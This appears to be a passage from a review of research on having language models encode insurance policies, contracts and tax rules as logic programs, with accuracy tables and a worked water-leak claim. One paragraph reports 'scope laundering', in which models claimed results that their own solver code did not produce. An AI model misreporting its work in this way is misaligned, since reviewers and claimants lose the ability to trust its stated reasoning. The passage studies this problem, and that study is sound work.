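- X1: excepted = hidden ∧ unknown
- E1: excluded = (days ≥ 14) ∧ ¬excepted
- Decision: pay = granted ∧ ¬excluded

L1 has no rule because it affects only the date of payment. The model then reads the homeowner's claim and sets "days" to 42 and the other four conditions to true. The program works out from these facts that the insurer pays, and it can list the rules it used as the citation.

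The program knows nothing about other policies, so its answer depends on the encoded rules by construction. Without the rule for X1, it would deny the claim. But this guarantee covers only the step from rules to decision, and errors can enter before that:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clause left out | The model writes no rule for X1 | The program denies the six-week leak |
| Condition mistranslated | X1 becomes "hidden or unknown" | It pays for a hidden leak that the homeowner knew about |
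| Fact misread | The model takes a call to a plumber in week six as proof of earlier knowledge | It denies the six-week leak |
| Ambiguity settled silently | E1 removes the whole loss, not just the damage after day 13 | It pays nothing for a visible leak, although the court in *Hicks* might have allowed part of the claim |

A program that lacks X1 will still wrongly deny the homeowner's claim, but it will now attach a proof and correctly cite E1 as the clause it relied on.

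The translating model can also rely on its training data instead of the policy's text. If a policy limits exception X1 to leaks of up to 30 days and the model writes the usual exception without that limit, the program will apply a term that the policy doesn't contain. Testers can check for this by editing the clause, translating the policy again and comparing the two programs.

An insurer has to translate each policy into rules only once, so it is practical to have an expert check the result. An error the expert misses will affect every claim under that policy.

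### Tests on insurance policies

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, ran an early test with nine yes-or-no questions about a simplified Chubb policy that pays cash for hospital stays. Seven models answered each question ten times. Five got seven of the nine questions right every time, an accuracy of 0.78, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.81 and o1-preview 0.88. Most errors were on two questions. In one, the claimant had punched their own face to impress friends, but the policy covers only sickness and accidental injury. In the other, a police officer's son had bitten the officer's ankle, so the exclusion for police service did not apply.

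The researchers then asked the models to translate the policy and the questions into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Six of the seven did worse than when they answered directly, scoring between 0.41 and 0.73. The seventh, o1-preview, scored 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined separate exclusions with "and", so a claimant lost cover only if they were, say, both a firefighter and at least 80.

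Results improved when the researchers supplied a list of the facts that any claim would contain. Three of the four models in this test scored 1.00, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.73. But the nine questions had also been translated into Prolog, so the models no longer had to read the facts, and whoever translated them had presumably already decided whether punching oneself counts as an accident.

Longer policies were harder even with this help. On two fertility benefits from a Stanford student health plan, o1's programs scored 0.95 and 0.87, and the other three models' programs scored between 0.37 and 0.72. GPT-4o left out a rule requiring a recent hormone test from age 39 onward. The smaller o3-mini applied an exception for premature ovarian failure to every woman aged 40 or over, so its program approved claims it should have refused. All of these models are now well out of date.

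In *ATA*, Peer and Stabinger (2025), who work for the Austrian company Otera, tested the whole process, including reading the facts, on private sets of travel, electronics and dental claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated policies of 20 to 50 pages into rules, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash read the claims, and a theorem prover decided the claims. Compared with Flash answering directly with reasoning, the rules raised accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9% on travel claims and from 73.1% to 74.0% on electronics, but lowered it from 91.5% to 88.6% on dental claims. The rules had an advantage in this comparison because the stronger model wrote them. When Pro answered the travel claims directly, it got 76.5% right.

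Peer and Stabinger then compared each travel rule with the policy's wording and corrected it, without looking at the test claims. Accuracy rose to 87.2%. Adding missing clauses, adding missing conditions and rewriting ambiguous definitions each contributed just under 5 percentage points. This is the best evidence that checking a translation is worth the effort, though the sample is small. The paper describes 130 travel claims, but its percentages fit a set of about 85 better. If the set was that size, the corrections fixed about a dozen decisions.

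### What the rules added for medical procedures

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system to help reviewers check whether American health plans cover a given procedure. A search model selects up to five passages from a plan's covered services and up to five from its exclusions. About 20 certified medical coders marked the passages that decide coverage, and the search model learned from their marks to prefer those passages to ones that merely share a topic. For example, the rule for an insulin pump may be under "durable medical equipment" rather than near the advice on diabetes.

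GPT-4.1 then describes the procedure with true-or-false attributes, such as whether it involves an implant, and turns the passages into rules about those attributes. A rule engine finds the matching rule and shows it to a human reviewer, who decides.

The paper reports a 4.5% gain in F1, which here scores the coverage decisions and not the citations, and a 44% cut in cost. The two figures seem to come from comparisons with different systems:

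| System | Text supplied | Accuracy | F1 | Reported cost for 11,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Retrieved passages | 0.87 | 0.93 | $22, plus $2,680 for training |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole document | 0.82 | 0.89 | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1 | Retrieved passages | 0.92 | 0.95 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini | Retrieved passages | 0.94 | 0.96 | $4,840 |

The F1 gain is relative to GPT-4.1 reading the whole document. The 44% cost reduction matches a comparison with GPT-5-mini ($2,702 for the rule engine against $4,840), which had a higher F1 than the rules. Given the same passages, every model that answered directly beat the rule engine. The search model therefore produced the improvement. The rules reduced it somewhat, but they also lowered the price and gave reasoning that a reviewer can trace.

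Even the lower reported price of 44 cents per procedure is doubtful. At GPT-5-mini's listed rate, it would buy about 1.8 million input tokens, but ten passages of the maximum length total about 15,000. The real saving could be trivial unless the estimate covers many plans at once.

The test may also contain very few refusals. If a plan covered every procedure in the test, F1 would equal 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*), where *a* is accuracy. The scores for the seven plans follow that formula closely. A test with so few refusals would provide little evidence about how well the system handles exclusions. Under the prompt given to GPT-4.1, no procedure should match more than one rule, so this design could not represent E1 and X1 applying to the same leak.

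In 73.5% of the system's errors, the wrong rule matched because GPT-4.1 had left a relevant attribute out of the rules. In the rest, no rule matched.

### When the file leaves out a fact

If the homeowner's file doesn't record whether anyone knew about the leak, Peer and Stabinger's program would probably deny the claim, just as it would if the homeowner had known, because it approves a claim only when it can prove cover. When it can't, it produces a counterexample, a scenario that fits the rules but in which the insurer doesn't pay, but a denial letter would still need to name the provision.

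Models that answer directly tend to make the opposite mistake. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested six of them on South Korea's reimbursement rules for three gynecologic cancers. For each of 74 drug regimens, the researchers wrote one case that met every condition, one that broke a condition, and one that left out necessary information. The models read the official guideline and had to answer "eligible", "ineligible" or "undeterminable". The models did not use a rule engine, which Seo and colleagues leave to future work.

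Overall accuracy on the 222 cases ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recognized 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of those with missing information. In 196 of their 235 errors, the models treated a missing fact as known, and in 188 of those they declared the patient eligible.

Many of the overlooked conditions were in subheadings or footnotes. Most models missed a requirement, stated only in footnotes, that prescriptions for some of the drugs come from certain hospitals. Telling the models to check every condition step by step made no significant difference.

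Seo and colleagues use a strict answer key. If the records don't mention earlier treatment, they count that fact as missing, whereas a doctor might assume there was none. An insurer has good reason to be equally strict about what a homeowner knew.

A program can handle missing facts better than either default if its rules accept "unknown" as a value. It would then report that the claim depends on X1 and prompt for what the homeowner knew. This works only if the model that reads the file leaves the missing value blank, and Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the model will often fill it in.

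### Whether the translation matches the contract

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested translations of clauses from ContractNLI, the collection of non-disclosure agreements. Five models translated each clause, and a statement about it, into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks what follows from a set of rules, then judged whether the clause proved the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers also had each model judge its own translation and answer directly without one. Accuracy was as follows (in percent):

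| Model | Direct answer | Model judges its translation | Solver judges the translation | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

For four of the five models, running the solver was less accurate than asking the model directly. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Unusable code explains only part of the solver's lower accuracy. Without the unusable code, the solver's accuracy would be about 64% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 59% for DeepSeek, still below their direct answers. Claude's solver score may be too low, because the errors the paper breaks down by type add up to only 12% of cases, not 25.5%.

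The main difficulty is deciding which unstated assumptions a translation may add. Wang and colleagues relabeled the data under strict logic and changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neither", mostly because the original answer relied on something the clause left unsaid. The leak claim has the same problem, since the pipe is "behind a wall" in the file and "hidden" in X1, and the program needs a rule that connects the two. The program can't prove valid claims if the translation has too few such rules, but a model that adds them freely may invent policy terms. When translating a clause about returning materials, one model was asked for background assumptions but added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not contain.

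Wang and colleagues also found that models often reported results that their own code did not produce when run. They call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% when unusable code is excluded. It closely resembles post-rationalization, with a formal proof in place of the citation. An easy remedy is for software to run the solver and ignore the result the model reports.

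Encoding clauses as rules ensures that the decision depends on those rules. The harder question is whether the answer rests on the contract, and that now depends on how accurately the model translates the clauses. Most of these models translated too poorly for the approach to be worthwhile.

#### Newer models and clearer rules

Translation works much better on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 got 38% of tax returns entirely right when it calculated them directly, and 66% with web search. When it translated the forms into a program in one pass, the program got 95% right, and 100% after the researchers used worked examples to find and repair errors. The comparison is slightly loose because, judging by the percentages, the direct answers were tested on about 50 returns and the programs on about 40.

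Tax forms suit this method unusually well because their boxes are numbered and the facts arrive already sorted. Insurers would have to write their own worked claims to repair a policy's translation. A program can also pass the tests and still be wrong. The test returns exercised about 73% of the programs' branches, and when Han and colleagues checked 50 of the calculations that Claude Opus 5.5 had encoded, six were wrong.

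Whether encoding helps also depends on the kind of rule. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 encoded four sets of rules and four other models read the facts. On airline baggage fees, three of the four models reached 0.94 to 1.00 accuracy, compared with at most 0.38 for direct answers. The direct answers averaged about 60 tokens, which left little room for arithmetic. On income tax, all four models scored 0.31, so the fault was probably in the encoded rules they shared. Encoding didn't help on workplace conduct rules, where the hard part is judging the facts. Deciding whether a leak behind a refrigerator is "hidden" requires the same kind of judgment.

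Their solver can also reveal ambiguity. For 94 of the 300 baggage questions, the encoded rules allowed more than one outcome, and the researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest. If the insurer encodes both readings of E1, a similar program could report that the policy pays nothing for a visible six-week leak under one reading and covers 13 days of damage under the other.

#### Checking a translation without an answer key

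In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate Texas statutes into logic, back into English and then into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 44.7% and 67.1% of rules passed before any repair. Some exceptions kept failing because the English version restated them as ordinary rules and the next translation reversed their meaning.

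This check would catch some garbled versions of X1, but it can't detect a condition that the model drops at the start, since both logical versions will lack it. It also handles one rule at a time, so it can't detect a missing clause. An insurer could catch missing clauses by requiring the translator to give every numbered clause either a rule or a reason for having none. L1 would pass, and a missing X1 would be easy to see.

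### Quoting or choosing the evidence first

A less demanding option is to make the model quote the deciding text before any verdict is reached. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) does this for spoken statements about traffic law. Its 7-billion-parameter model restates the claim, picks one of five retrieved rules, quotes the deciding words and marks whether they match the claim. A program turns that comparison into a verdict.

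On 141 test claims, this method was about as accurate as asking the same model for a verdict directly (80.1% against 78.7%). But it made 5 serious errors, calling a true claim false or a false one true, compared with 13 for the direct approach. Among correct verdicts, the share with the right citation rose from 75% to 85%. The model was also more cautious, and caught 39 of the 59 false claims instead of 45. The researchers did not test quotation separately from restating and matching, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A 14-billion-parameter model made 13 serious errors with the same prompt.

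When Forcha and colleagues showed the model only 75-word excerpts of each rule, without the rest of the section, serious errors rose from 5 to 15. Their system chooses a single rule for each claim, so on the leak policy it could quote E1 perfectly and confirm the denial.

A requirement for exact quotation should allow for omitted text. Xu and colleagues found that a model often joined a section's opening words to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between them. A plain text match would reject such a quotation as invented, so they accept it if every piece appears word for word in the statute. For insurance, the checker should also examine the skipped text, because it could contain the exception.

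*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes a simple check of this sort, which flags a statement if the cited article contains a word such as "except" and the statement leaves out the exception. The check would help with policies that print an exception inside the exclusion, but it would miss X1, which is a separate clause.

The evidence for choosing passages before answering is mixed. In Pokharel and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.92 when it received only the passages a trained search model had selected. Wang and colleagues had each model pick out the relevant clauses itself, as part of a longer structured prompt, and direct answers became 4 to 16 percentage points less accurate. That prompt also asked for background assumptions, which their strict labels penalize, so the drop may have little to do with choosing evidence first.
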